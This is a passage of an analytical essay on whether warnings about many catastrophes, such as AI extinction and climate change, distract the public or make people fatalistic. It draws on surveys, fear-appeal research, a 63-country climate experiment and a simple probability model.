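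He also describes a kind of displacement that bears more directly on publicising many scenarios, in which people sometimes fix on one AI catastrophe and let it override all the others. Someone who most fears that the wrong country will build the most powerful AI wants to speed up development, while someone who most fears losing control of AI wants to slow it down. President Trump has opposed a slowdown on the grounds that China would gain an advantage. Here, fear of one scenario weakens the response to another because the remedies conflict. The remedies for climate change and AI risk don't seem to conflict in this way, since making AI safe doesn't require burning more coal.

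Lennard and Mowshowitz are partly talking about different things. Mowshowitz is mostly describing what individuals think, while Lennard is describing what executives get journalists and politicians to discuss. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were human, makes the same distinction. It concludes that the Zurich experiments are evidence against the idea that individuals are distracted, but do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

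Institutions seem to have kept paying attention to AI's other dangers in 2023, when warnings of extinction by AI first got wide publicity. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million that August to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, more than its total grants to the group from 2019 to 2021. But the British government's AI summit in November gave three of its four roundtables on risk to subjects related to existential risk, though an international meeting is a natural place to discuss global dangers. Nobody knows what these bodies would have done without the warnings. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who used to argue that worry about extinction distracts people from AI's other dangers, has publicly said that he was wrong, and he doesn't think it has distracted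 policymakers either.

A poll from the month after the executives' warnings also gives Lennard's view little support. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the reporters that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then brought up *The Terminator*, so he seems to have worried about both. But a single poll can't show whether concern about jobs would have been higher without the warnings.

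### Separate groups

Schliesser takes the people who fear AI and the people who fear climate catastrophe to be almost separate groups. He suspects that in many societies climate alarm has become associated with the centre-left and AI alarm with the libertarian right. He also notes that some of those who fear AI are optimistic that technology will deal with climate change. Those people would not have volunteered for a climate group anyway.

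Separate groups can still compete for newcomers. A student with time for only a few campaigns might join one about AI when she would otherwise have joined the climate movement, and a count of people who had switched causes would not include her. The groups can also compete for the same minister's time, even if no voter cares about both causes.

Schliesser was writing about scientifically literate people with apocalyptic views, and the wider public divides differently. In the October poll, about three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Democrats were also more likely to think it very important to limit AI's harm to the environment. So among ordinary voters, worries about AI and the environment are both more common among Democrats, and many people probably have both.

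### Polls on AI and climate change

Chapman University in California surveys Americans every year about their fears. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026, fears about AI entered the top ten for the first time. AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy seventh, both well above climate change, which was still in the top 25.

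A ranking of fears is a poor guide to displacement, because a new fear can push others down the list even if nobody fears them any less. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50% of people fear climate change and it ranks tenth. If five AI fears then enter the list at 55% each, climate change drops to fifteenth, though just as many people fear it. The AI fears that actually ranked high were also not about extinction.

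Levels of worry are a more useful measure, and for climate change they have held up. Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high* (2026) reports that 44% of Americans worried a great deal about global warming in Gallup's March 2026 poll, the third-highest figure since 1989, after 46% in 2020 and 45% in 2017. Over those years AI went from a specialist subject to a national fear, and climate worry ended up about where it had been. It might have risen without AI, and the poll came six months before Coxon's post. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) describes climate change as overshadowed in the election year by prices, the Middle East and AI. Yet more than half of Americans still told the Pew Research Center that it was at least a moderately big problem. The pattern was much the same in the pandemic.

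Worry about AI can also combine with worry about the environment. In AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025), 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's effect on the environment, and more were concerned about AI than about meat production or air travel. EPIC, the University of Chicago energy institute that co-sponsored the survey, reports in *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* that Democrats and Republicans disagreed less about AI than about any of the other industries. A campaign against a data centre can therefore recruit people who would never join a climate group. But these people are worried about the electricity it uses, and a story about an AI that destroys humanity to make paperclips would probably not have the same effect.

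When people do weigh AI against other dangers, they often rank it lower. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to talk to the public about AI, notes that most people favour strong regulation of AI but give it low priority compared with other issues. The research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans about the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. Of those who disagreed, 36% (roughly one in ten Americans overall) gave as a reason that other things mattered more, and many of them named climate change.

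## Whether people who expect catastrophe stop acting

Pinker's main evidence that pessimists give up was one result from the 2013 survey. He wrote that among people who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, a majority agreed that the outlook was grim, so people had to put themselves and their loved ones first. He reported this result correctly but left out other answers from the same people, which make it doubtful that many of them had given up.

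### The survey behind Pinker's claim

Randle and Eckersley (2015), in *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*, questioned 2,073 adults in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. The respondents came from an online panel, with quotas for age, sex and region in each country. They rated from 0 to 10 how likely it was that "our existing way of life" would end in the next 100 years, and how likely it was that humans would be wiped out. Just over half (54%) put the chance of losing our way of life at 50% or more, and 24% put the chance of extinction that high. (Pinker's "probably" is slightly generous, since 5 on the scale meant a "fairly good possibility" and "probable" was 7.)

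Everyone then saw six statements, two for each of three responses to the future that Randle and Eckersley call nihilism, fundamentalism and activism. People could agree with as many as they liked. The table shows the percentage who agreed, grouped by how likely they thought each outcome was.

| Statement (shortened) | Way of life ends: under 50% | Way of life ends: 50% or more | Extinction: under 50% | Extinction: 50% or more |
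|---|---|---|---|---|
| The future looks grim, so we have to look after our own | 42 | 52 | 44 | 60 |
| We should enjoy life now and not worry about the world's future | 35 | 33 | 32 | 38 |
| We are facing a final conflict between good and evil | 27 | 44 | 29 | 58 |
| We need to return to traditional religious teachings | 31 | 39 | 31 | 47 |
| We need to transform our worldview and way of life | 77 | 79 | 78 | 77 |
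| Hope rests with a growing global movement | 70 | 66 | 69 | 65 |

Pinker's majority is the 52% in the first row. However, 42% of those who thought our way of life was safer also agreed, so the difference between the groups is only ten percentage points. The wording probably explains some of that difference. Someone who thinks the future looks bright can't easily agree with a statement that starts by calling it grim, whatever she intends to do. The statement about enjoying life now doesn't have this problem and is closer to Pinker's summary of fatalism, "Eat, drink, and be merry, for tomorrow we die!" People who expected our way of life to end were slightly less likely than others to agree with it, though people who expected extinction were slightly more likely to.

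Many people also endorsed both withdrawal and change. Randle and Eckersley don't report the overlap, but we can calculate a minimum. Of those who gave our way of life an even chance or worse of surviving, 52% agreed with looking after their own and 79% agreed with transforming how we live. Those shares add up to 131%, so at least 31% must have agreed with both. At a minimum, then, about three in five of the people in Pinker's majority also thought that we need to transform our worldview and way of life. It is hard to count them as people who see no point in trying. The two answers are compatible, since a father might campaign against a coal plant because he is looking after his children.

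But agreeing that "we" need to change takes no effort, and survey respondents tend to agree with many of the statements they are shown. Randle and Eckersley did not ask respondents what they had done, or whether they thought the catastrophe could be prevented. So the survey neither refutes Pinker nor shows that pessimists stop acting.

Advocates of publicity can't take much comfort from it either. If expecting a catastrophe made people want to change the world, agreement with the activist statements should have been higher among those who expected one. It was about the same for transforming how we live, and about four points lower for putting hope in a global movement. (With nearly 80% of everyone in favour of transformation, there wasn't much room for it to rise.)

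By far the largest difference is in the share who saw a final conflict between good and evil, which was twice as high among people who thought extinction likely. Many who saw such a conflict may have got the idea from religion, in which case we can learn little from their answers about the effect of doom scenarios. The question about our way of life has a different problem, because an environmentalist who hopes that rich countries will abandon fossil fuels and live more simply might say that our existing way of life is very likely to end, and welcome the change.

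Another result counts mildly against Pinker. People who thought extinction more likely also tended to be more concerned about global issues such as climate change, war and the supply of fresh water, though people can be very concerned and still not act. The correlation was 0.26, so one answer accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other.

### Surveys of climate fatalism

Climate researchers have asked more directly whether people think a catastrophe can be stopped. Mayer and Smith (2019), in *Unstoppable climate change?*, used two international surveys of more than 50,000 people in 48 countries. People were more likely to have changed their behaviour because of climate change, and to be willing to pay to address it, if they saw it as a danger, and less likely if they believed it was unstoppable.

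How strongly a sense of danger was associated with action also depended on whether people thought climate change could be stopped. This is the best survey evidence for the last step in Pinker's argument, that people who think nothing can be done will do less. It is also evidence that the argument needs the step before it, because fear of climate change by itself was associated with more action. The main weakness is that people reported their own behaviour, and those who consider climate change hopeless may under-report what they do, such as insulating their lofts.

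Fatalism about the climate is fairly common, but it is a minority view. Ipsos' *Climate fatalism grips young people worldwide* reports a poll of 20,000 people in 27 countries in which a fifth of those under 35 said it was too late to fix the climate crisis. The Irish Times (2022) reports a survey that year by Peritia, a research project on trust in science, in which 30% of people in Germany and 18% in Ireland agreed that climate change was beyond control and that it was too late to do anything about it.

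Far more people expect efforts to curb global warming to fail than think success is impossible. Clean Energy Wire describes surveys, cited by the Munich Security Conference, in which over half of Germans thought international efforts were bound to fail. If that figure is roughly comparable with Peritia's 30%, at least a fifth of Germans expect governments to fail at something they think could still be done. These people are pessimistic about politicians, and some may be angry enough to protest.

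In *The relevance of behavioral patterns in dealing with human-induced climate change*, Grüner and Mußhoff (2026) asked 1,510 researchers around the world what helps or hinders climate action. The researchers named climate anxiety as one of the main drivers of action, and listed avoiding information and "mass numbing", roughly the tendency to feel less as the number of victims grows, among the main barriers. *I have no future*, a comment article on "climate doomism", argues that believing it is too late produces despair and undermines action. Both could be right, since an anxious person may think there is a great deal left to save. But neither the survey of expert opinion nor the article's argument measures what anxious or despairing people do.

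### Beliefs about the end of the world

The most detailed recent study, *End of world beliefs are common* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026), covers dangers other than climate change, including AI. The researchers developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies, then gave it to 1,409 Americans. They chose a sample of Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Nearly a third of the respondents believed the world would end in their lifetime.

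The questionnaire measures five beliefs about the end of the world: how near it is, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will, how much personal control one has over it, and whether it will ultimately be good or bad. Each participant then answered questions about one kind of risk, chosen at random from economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological risks. The technological risks included AI and disinformation. Participants rated how severe the risk was, how much of it they would tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action against it. The extreme actions included spending 10% of American GDP on the problem, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government (StudyFinds, *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe*, 2026).

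| Belief about the end of the world | How people who held it more strongly responded |
|---|---|
| It is near | Saw the risk as more severe; supported extreme action more |
| Humans will cause it | Saw the risk as more severe |
| A supernatural force will cause it | Supported extreme action less |
| I have some control over it | Tolerated more risk; supported extreme action more |
| It will turn out to be good | Tolerated more risk; supported extreme action more |

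People in this survey who thought the end was near were more willing than others to take drastic measures to prevent it, which suggests that expecting doom did not make them passive. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, notes that doomsday movements have sometimes sparked revolutions and sometimes encouraged people to wait. The passive people in the survey tended to be those who thought the end was in God's hands. That pattern may not hold everywhere, since *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, a study of religion and climate change, describes the evidence on end-times beliefs and climate attitudes as mixed.

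Billet and colleagues could not explain why people who welcomed the end also favoured extreme action to prevent disasters. The measure may partly reflect a taste for drastic politics, since someone who would like to overthrow the government anyway might agree to do it for the sake of the climate. Supporting martial law is also very different from the patient work that most people who warn about existential risks want. These answers are better evidence about overreaction than about how many people would give money or write to a politician.

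The patterns also come from combining answers about all five kinds of risk. Only about 280 people answered about each kind, so the survey could easily have missed a difference between, for example, responses to AI and to a pandemic.

In UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, Billet says that dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change. But he told DW, in *American apocalypse* (2026), that people who expect the world to end in their lifetime fear global risks more and "want to take costly action to stop them". His survey supports the second remark much better than the first. In the first, he may be thinking of a minority of young people whose loss of motivation doesn't show up in the averages.

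### Which comes first

None of these surveys can show that a belief caused anyone to act or to stop acting. Someone who doesn't want to give up his car has a motive to believe that it is too late to save the climate. The World Economic Forum's *Too late to save the planet?* (2023) reports researchers' view that "too late" has become the favourite claim of people who used to doubt climate change. If these people did nothing then and still do nothing now, fatalism is a new excuse for their inaction and didn't cause it. The same article says that many people who want to help also think it is too late, because the problem overwhelms them. Pinker is worried about this second group, but a survey can't distinguish them from the former sceptics.

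A researcher who finds that activists are unusually pessimistic could also easily make the opposite mistake and conclude that pessimism made them active. Someone who joins a climate group will read more about melting ice sheets than her neighbours do, and will probably follow several disappointing summits, so she may well become gloomier than they are only after joining.

Other traits can cause both fatalism and inaction. For example, people who distrust governments have a reason to doubt that climate change will be stopped, and a separate reason to oppose paying a tax to stop it. They would be fatalistic and unwilling to pay even if neither attitude affected the other.

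The first problem makes fatalism look more harmful than it is, and the second makes gloom look more useful than it is. Nobody knows how large either error is. Researchers could learn more by following the same people for several years to see whether those who lose hope then do less, or by trying to change the beliefs of randomly chosen people. *Wired to fail?* describes a large experiment of the second kind, planned for spring 2026. Some participants would read that human psychology makes inaction on climate change natural, others would read about successful campaigns, and a third group would read something unrelated. The researchers wanted to know whether telling people that inaction is inevitable makes them more fatalistic.

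In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some of 568 Americans a short course in weighing the probability of a harm against its size. The median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5% among those who took the course and 12% among those who didn't. Yet both groups gave preventing extinction almost exactly the same priority relative to healthcare, education and other issues, averaging −0.69 with the course and −0.68 without it on a scale from −3 to 3.

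So the fall in the estimate from 12% to 5% made no visible difference in either direction. This fits neither Pinker's expectation that higher estimates discourage people nor advocates' expectation that they make people care more. However, other effects of the course may have offset any effect of the lower estimate, and this change is very different from being told that everyone will almost certainly die.

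### Likely and unavoidable

The surveys fit together if thinking a catastrophe likely and thinking it unavoidable have different effects. In the climate surveys, people who saw a danger did more and people who thought it unstoppable did less. In Billet and colleagues' survey, people who thought the end was near supported more action and people who left it to God supported less. (Leaving it to God isn't quite the same as thinking it unavoidable, since some believers may also think that God's plan is a good one and that nobody should interfere with it.)

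Most people seem to think that extinction is a real but avoidable danger. In one of Coleman and colleagues' surveys, 185 Americans gave a median chance of extinction in the next 100 years of 5%, which is high for such a severe outcome. But 92% said that humanity could take actions that would reduce the risk at least slightly. This was easy to agree with, because even someone who thought we could cut the risk only from 99% to 98% should say yes. In another sample, 67% leaned towards agreeing with the stronger claim that society could "meaningfully" reduce the risk this century.

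A simple calculation gives the share of fatalists at which warnings would start to lower the total effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15% of people who think a catastrophe unlikely give money to prevent it. Among those who think it likely, 30% of the people who believe it can be prevented give, and 10% of the fatalists do. If the beliefs cause these differences, and f is the share of newly alarmed people who become fatalists, the share of them who give will be

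0.30(1 − f) + 0.10f = 0.30 − 0.20f.

This is below the original 15% only if f is more than 0.75, so with these numbers Pinker would be right about the total only if more than three-quarters of the people alarmed by the warnings also lost hope. The threshold would be lower if alarm added less to giving. If believers in prevention gave 18% of the time instead of 30%, warnings would reduce total giving if more than three in eight of the newly alarmed lost hope.

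Surveys can't be used to estimate f, because they measure how many people are fatalistic but not how many of them lost hope after reading a warning. Pinker's argument depends on many people going from thinking catastrophe is likely to thinking it is unavoidable, and the 2013 survey contains no evidence that this happens.

People who think a catastrophe can be prevented may still do nothing about it. When Coleman and colleagues asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues by importance, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The same people rated, from 1 to 7, how much various actors could do to reduce the risk of extinction. Governments scored 5.8, companies 4.9 and social movements 4.0, but a typical citizen scored 3.0. Someone who gives those answers still thinks the risk can be reduced but sees that as somebody else's job,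 so hearing about fewer catastrophes would not give her a reason to act.

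## Whether frightening climate messages raise or lower action

Experiments can come closer than surveys to showing whether a warning makes people give up, because researchers decide at random who reads it. Researchers have run more such experiments on climate change than on any other danger to civilisation. Psychologists use the term "fear appeal" for a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. They were arguing about fear appeals in health campaigns long before anyone used them in messages about climate change.

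### Controlling the danger or the fear

In some early experiments, more frightening messages persuaded more people, but in others they persuaded fewer or had the opposite of the intended effect. The communication researcher Kim Witte offered an explanation in 1992 in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*. Her extended parallel process model describes two judgements that a person makes, one after the other.

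A person who receives a frightening message first judges how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to happen to her. If she thinks it trivial or unlikely, she ignores the message. If it frightens her, she then judges whether the recommended action would work and whether she could carry it out. If she believes both, she acts on the message, which Witte calls controlling the danger. Otherwise, she tries to control her fear instead. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short guide from an American university consortium, explains that people in this position distance themselves emotionally from the risk or deny it.

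Columbia University's *The Extended Parallel Process Model* uses seat belts as its example. After watching a film about a crash, a driver can fasten his belt, but a passenger on a coach without belts can only tell himself that coaches hardly ever crash.

In this model, a stronger warning makes some people act and others turn away, depending on whether they see a remedy. That would explain the conflicting results, but it could also explain almost any result, since researchers can always blame a failed message on readers who saw no remedy. The model is testable only if researchers measure or control readers' beliefs about the remedy separately from the message's effect.

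Witte's model explains what Pinker did not, which is how people go from thinking "this is terrible" to doing nothing. But it doesn't quite describe fatalism, because someone who controls her fear may persuade herself that no catastrophe is coming. She may also stop helping, but a survey that counted only fatalists would miss her. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) applied the model to environmental risks as well as health, so climate change is a natural place to test it.

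### Fifty years of fear appeals

The largest collection of evidence on fear appeals is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. It combined 127 articles with 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. The experiments dated from 1962 to 2014, according to *There is something to fear* (University of Illinois College of LAS, 2015). Each compared people who saw a frightening message with people who didn't, or who saw a less frightening one, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

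The frightening messages had a modest effect, though one large enough to be useful for a leaflet. On average, they moved people 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, so a typical person who saw one was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group. With no effect, that figure would be 50%.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested predictions from the main theories of fear appeals, including these:

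| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Very frightening messages work less well than moderately frightening ones | Not supported |
| Very frightening messages work better than moderately frightening ones | Partly supported |
| Messages that offer no assurance about the remedy backfire | Not supported |
| Messages that offer no assurance about the remedy work less well | Supported |
| Messages work better if they ask for one action rather than a repeated one | Supported |

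The assurance could be that the recommended action works or that the reader is capable of it. Messages without it were less effective, but on average they didn't do harm. This counts against the view that frightening people without offering a remedy usually makes matters worse. The first two results are also fairly reliable, because they come only from experiments that tested several levels of fear. In comparisons between experiments, a message that one team called moderate might have been one that another team called mild.

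Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, said there were "no identifiable circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire. That is true on average but not in every experiment. *Misinformation lingers in memory* cites a study in which pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. A minority of people may also give up even when fear appeals do not backfire on average.

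Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015) reports that Albarracín herself recommended against using fear alone and thought that training people in the skills they needed would usually work better. She also pointed out that the studies compared more frightening content with less frightening content, not frightened people with calm ones. Only 71 of the 248 studies measured how afraid people were.

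Other specialists are much more sceptical of fear appeals. A 2013 meta-analysis found negative effects, and *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a continuing dispute in which opponents say that fear appeals provoke defensive reactions and rarely work. Evidence on behaviour can be very thin. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that a frightening flipchart made no difference to how many people had a tetanus vaccination.

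A bigger problem with applying this research to existential risks is that most of it concerns personal health, where one person's action is enough. A woman who has a tetanus vaccination protects herself even if nobody else has one. But if she stops flying, the climate will hardly change unless millions of others do something similar, and she may reasonably doubt that they will. Existential risks also call for years of repeated effort, and fear appeals work less well for repeated actions. The average effect of 0.29 therefore probably overstates what a doom scenario will achieve.

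### The 63-country experiment

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing Pinker's charge. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues asked other researchers for ways to encourage climate action and chose 11 of the 36 proposals. Between July 2022 and July 2023 they tested them on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Each participant got one of the 11 at random or, in the comparison group, read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

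One of the 11 was a text in the "doom and gloom" style. It told readers who worried about polar bears and rising seas that they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible", and that other threats were closer and much more catastrophic. This was a small instance of scenario proliferation. Participants rated their emotions, including hope, fear and helplessness, before and after reading it.

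Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine policies, such as carbon taxes. They also said whether they would share a post about eating less meat and dairy. Finally, they could do a boring task to have real trees planted. Each page had 60 numbers, and participants had to pick out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one tree for each page finished, up to eight. People could stop whenever they liked.

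The doom text had opposite effects on the last two measures. It raised willingness to share the post by 12.1%, more than any of the other ten did, with a 94% chance that the true figure lay between 9.8% and 14.6%. But people who read it planted fewer trees than those who read the Dickens text.

The rise in sharing is evidence against fatalism, because the post offered a remedy. It said going without meat and dairy for two meals a day could cut a person's food-related emissions by 60%, and called this an easy way to fight climate change. People who thought nothing could be done would have little reason to pass that on. However, agreeing to share a post takes a few seconds, and the sharing figure leaves out the third of participants who didn't use social media.

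The fall in tree planting is the best experimental evidence for Pinker's view. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that planting a few trees may seem futile to people thinking about the consequences of climate change. They also suggest that some participants may have just wanted to finish. Participants expected the whole study to last about 15 minutes, and the proposals that reduced tree planting were the ones that took longest, so people could have spent several minutes on the first part alone.

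The other proposals that reduced tree planting make the more ordinary explanation more likely. In one, people wrote a letter to a child who would read it in 2055, describing what they had done and wanted to do to protect the planet. In another, they read a flier that invited them to work with others, and answered 15 questions about it. Neither was a message of doom, so despair is an unlikely reason for the drop in those groups.

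Time may not fully explain the negative effects, since some remained when the researchers adjusted for how long each proposal took. After this adjustment, five proposals appeared to increase tree planting, including a short statement that 99% of climate scientists agree and a patriotic appeal, but not the doom text. The adjustment is imperfect because people who take longer over a text may differ from those who hurry through it. A better test would give the comparison group an equally long and tiring task.

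The drop seems to have been small. In the comparison group, 53.1% of people finished all eight pages, against 50.7% of the whole sample. If the twelve groups were about equal in size, about 50.5% finished in the other eleven groups combined, a gap of less than three percentage points. The doom text may have done worse than this average, but most people who read the various messages were evidently still willing to plant trees.

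Another possible explanation is that people felt they had done enough by agreeing to share the post, much as Weber's farmers took one precaution and then stopped. The data give this little support, because in all twelve groups people willing to share the post also planted more trees than those who weren't. This doesn't rule the explanation out, since keen environmentalists probably do more of both, but sharing wasn't a general substitute for planting.

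The task is a rather poor stand-in for the behaviour that worries Pinker. Picking out numbers on a screen is little like voting for a carbon tax or giving to a campaign, and a committed activist might skip the task because they think trees do little about climate change. The ratings of hope and helplessness could help explain the drop in tree planting. If it occurred mainly among people who felt more helpless after reading the text, that would support Pinker, but if it was just as large among everyone else, boredom would be a more likely explanation.

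In a related experiment, other researchers asked academics and members of the public to predict some of the results for American participants. The academics were better at predicting changes in belief and policy support. But neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting, and neither could beat simple rules such as assuming no effect. This is a good reason to be wary of confident intuitions about how readers respond to warnings, whether from Pinker or his opponents.

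### Warnings that people refuse to believe

The doom text also affected people differently, reducing support for climate policies among participants whose belief in climate change was very low to moderate. These readers may have thought the text was exaggerated and trusted the policies' supporters a little less, so the drop in support doesn't necessarily mean they despaired.

Feinberg and Willer (2011), in *Apocalypse Soon?*, had already proposed a reason for this kind of reaction. Many people believe that the world is basically fair and orderly. A message that innocent children will suffer because of their grandparents' emissions contradicts that belief, and doubting the message is easier than giving up the belief. In the experiments, dire messages that offered no solution made people with a strong belief in a just world more sceptical about global warming, while dire messages that offered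 a solution made such people less sceptical.

Witte's model would predict much the same result, since a solution turned denial into acceptance. If the finding holds, people who write about catastrophes could avoid the harm by adding a remedy. But the experiments were small. The first had 97 students from Berkeley, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, and the second had 45 people recruited online, according to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*. For an experiment with 45 people in two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the effect must be about 0.85 standard deviations, almost three times the average in the fear-appeal studies.

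Feinberg and Willer came to share this concern. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), they and two other researchers called the original studies underpowered, meaning too small to detect realistic effects reliably, and proposed replications with 6,860 people. The 2011 hypothesis is still sensible, but the original studies are weak evidence for it by themselves. The 63-country experiment gives it some indirect support, although the people who reacted badly there were those who doubted climate change, and the researchers didn't ask whether they believed in a just world.

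Alarming language doesn't always put people off. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* reports an experiment with 10,527 people. Some read that scientists agree humans are causing climate change, and others read that scientists also agree it is a crisis. The first message corrected many people's underestimates of the scientific agreement and slightly increased their belief in climate change. Adding that climate change is a crisis made the message neither more nor less effective. Both messages worked better on people who trusted climate scientists less or were further to the right. Neither directly increased support for public action. However, calling climate change a crisis is milder than describing a long list of frightening outcomes, and is unlikely to have made many readers lose hope.

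The experiments so far suggest that fear is better at getting attention than at getting people to act. O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole reached a similar view in *Fear Won't Do It* (2009), based on two studies of pictures and symbols of climate change. Frightening images attracted people's attention but were generally ineffective at getting them personally involved. Frightening messages may therefore suit advocates who want coverage but not campaigners who want volunteers.

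### Messages that offer something to do

If the lack of a remedy stops frightened people from acting, messages about successful action should work better. The 63-country experiment tested one such message, which said that there was still "a window of opportunity", that change depended on people coming together to demand it, and that people had solved global problems before, such as the damage to the ozone layer. It increased support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was already modest to high. But it didn't get them to plant more trees than the comparison group, so a hopeful message didn't overcome the tedium of the task either.

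*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour closer to what campaigners want. It tested how 17 messages affected 31,324 Americans' public advocacy, such as joining a climate group or committing to attend a demonstration, and their political and financial advocacy. The most consistently effective message described successful campaigns and said that taking part would make people happier. It raised advocacy by up to 10 percentage points.

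One of its examples was the Sunrise Movement, a group of young activists that had pressed American politicians for climate legislation. This kind of example addresses collective efficacy, the belief that people can succeed by acting together. It seems well suited to people like the respondents in Coleman and colleagues' survey, who thought governments could do much more about the risk of extinction than ordinary citizens could. Someone who believes this can still see a point in joining a group that pressures governments.

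But people who received the successful message read about the campaigns, were told that activism would make them happy and connect them with others, and wrote about such experiences of their own. The experiment can't show how much each of these contributed. The promise of connection may have had more effect than the evidence that campaigns work.

Another of the most effective messages warned that pollution was spoiling America's national parks and that people had to fight it "before it is too late". It appealed to purity and sanctity, and had positive effects even among Republicans. So a message about serious damage can be among the best at getting people to act, but this one described places that its readers could picture and wanted to protect, and it implied that there was still time.

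Telling people about their own contribution to the problem seems less useful. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* reports that carbon footprint feedback, which environmental organisations widely promote, failed to change people's behaviour. One possible reason is that the feedback confirms how little difference any one person makes.

These results fit a modified version of Witte's model. How frightening a message is seems to matter less than whether readers believe that action would help. For a collective danger, they have to believe this about a group's actions as well as their own. The effect also depends on the audience, since a message that moves convinced readers to share it may annoy doubtful ones, and on what the message asks people to do, because they share a post far more readily than they do a chore.

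A climate campaigner can point to a law that activists helped to pass. A writer who thinks nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence can't honestly promise that the problem is solvable, but she can describe a specific treaty or law people could campaign for. It is uncertain whether readers would find such a proposal as encouraging as a campaign that has already succeeded.

### One message and years of headlines

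Each of these experiments measured the effect of reading one more message about the climate. By 2022 most participants had already seen years of climate news, including those in the control group, who read Dickens. If that news had made some of them fatalistic, random assignment would have spread the fatalists evenly across the groups, so comparing the groups would not show this harm, or any benefit the news had. In the 63-country experiment, average belief in climate change was already 85.7 out of 100, and years of publicity may be part of the reason.

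Repeated warnings could have different effects from a single one. Someone might look for a way to help after reading her first account of a catastrophe, but conclude by the twentieth that nobody is listening. Another reader might feel paralysed by the first account, then gradually learn what other people are doing and join them. Researchers can't distinguish these two readers with a questionnaire that takes a few minutes.

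Participants in the experiments also have to get through the message to finish the study, while people at home can stop at any point. If frightened people mostly protect themselves by not reading any further, as Witte's model suggests, these experiments will underestimate how many people stop reading frightening articles.

The doom text described terrible consequences but didn't explicitly say that it was too late to act. The experiment planned for spring 2026, in which some people read that inaction is natural, comes closer to testing the "doomist" messages that worry Davidson and Kemp. To test Pinker's claim properly, researchers would have to send people frightening stories for months, tell some of them that a remedy exists and others that none does, and then see who still gave money or attended meetings.

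## Whether several dangers at once make cooperation less worthwhile

Pinker feared that reasonable people would give up, and in some circumstances giving up might be reasonable. A woman who stops working on climate change because she expects AI to kill everyone may still be quite able to worry about the climate, but see no point in protecting it if nobody will be alive to benefit. Whether she is right depends on how large the danger from AI is, whether anyone can reduce it, and when each catastrophe would happen.

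### Two dangers that would each kill everyone

Let p be the chance of an AI catastrophe this century and q the chance of a climate catastrophe. Suppose that they are independent and that either would end humanity. Humanity survives only if it escapes both, so its chance of survival is (1 − p)(1 − q). Removing the climate danger completely would raise that to 1 − p, a gain of

(1 − p) − (1 − p)(1 − q) = q(1 − p).

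The factor 1 − p appears because preventing the climate catastrophe saves nobody if AI kills everyone anyway. With q at 10%, the gain shrinks as p rises:

| Chance of AI catastrophe | Survival now | Survival without the climate danger | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 90% | 9 points |
| 50% | 45% | 50% | 5 points |
| 90% | 9% | 10% | 1 point |

If an AI catastrophe is nearly certain, most of the reason to prevent a second form of extinction disappears, but a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe removes only a tenth of that reason.

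The size of the dangers matters far more than their number. In the earlier example of ten independent catastrophes with a 2% chance each, a reader who knows of only one would expect removing it to raise the chance of survival by 2 percentage points. Once she knows about the other nine, the expected gain falls by about a sixth, to 0.02 × 0.98⁹, or about 1.7 points.

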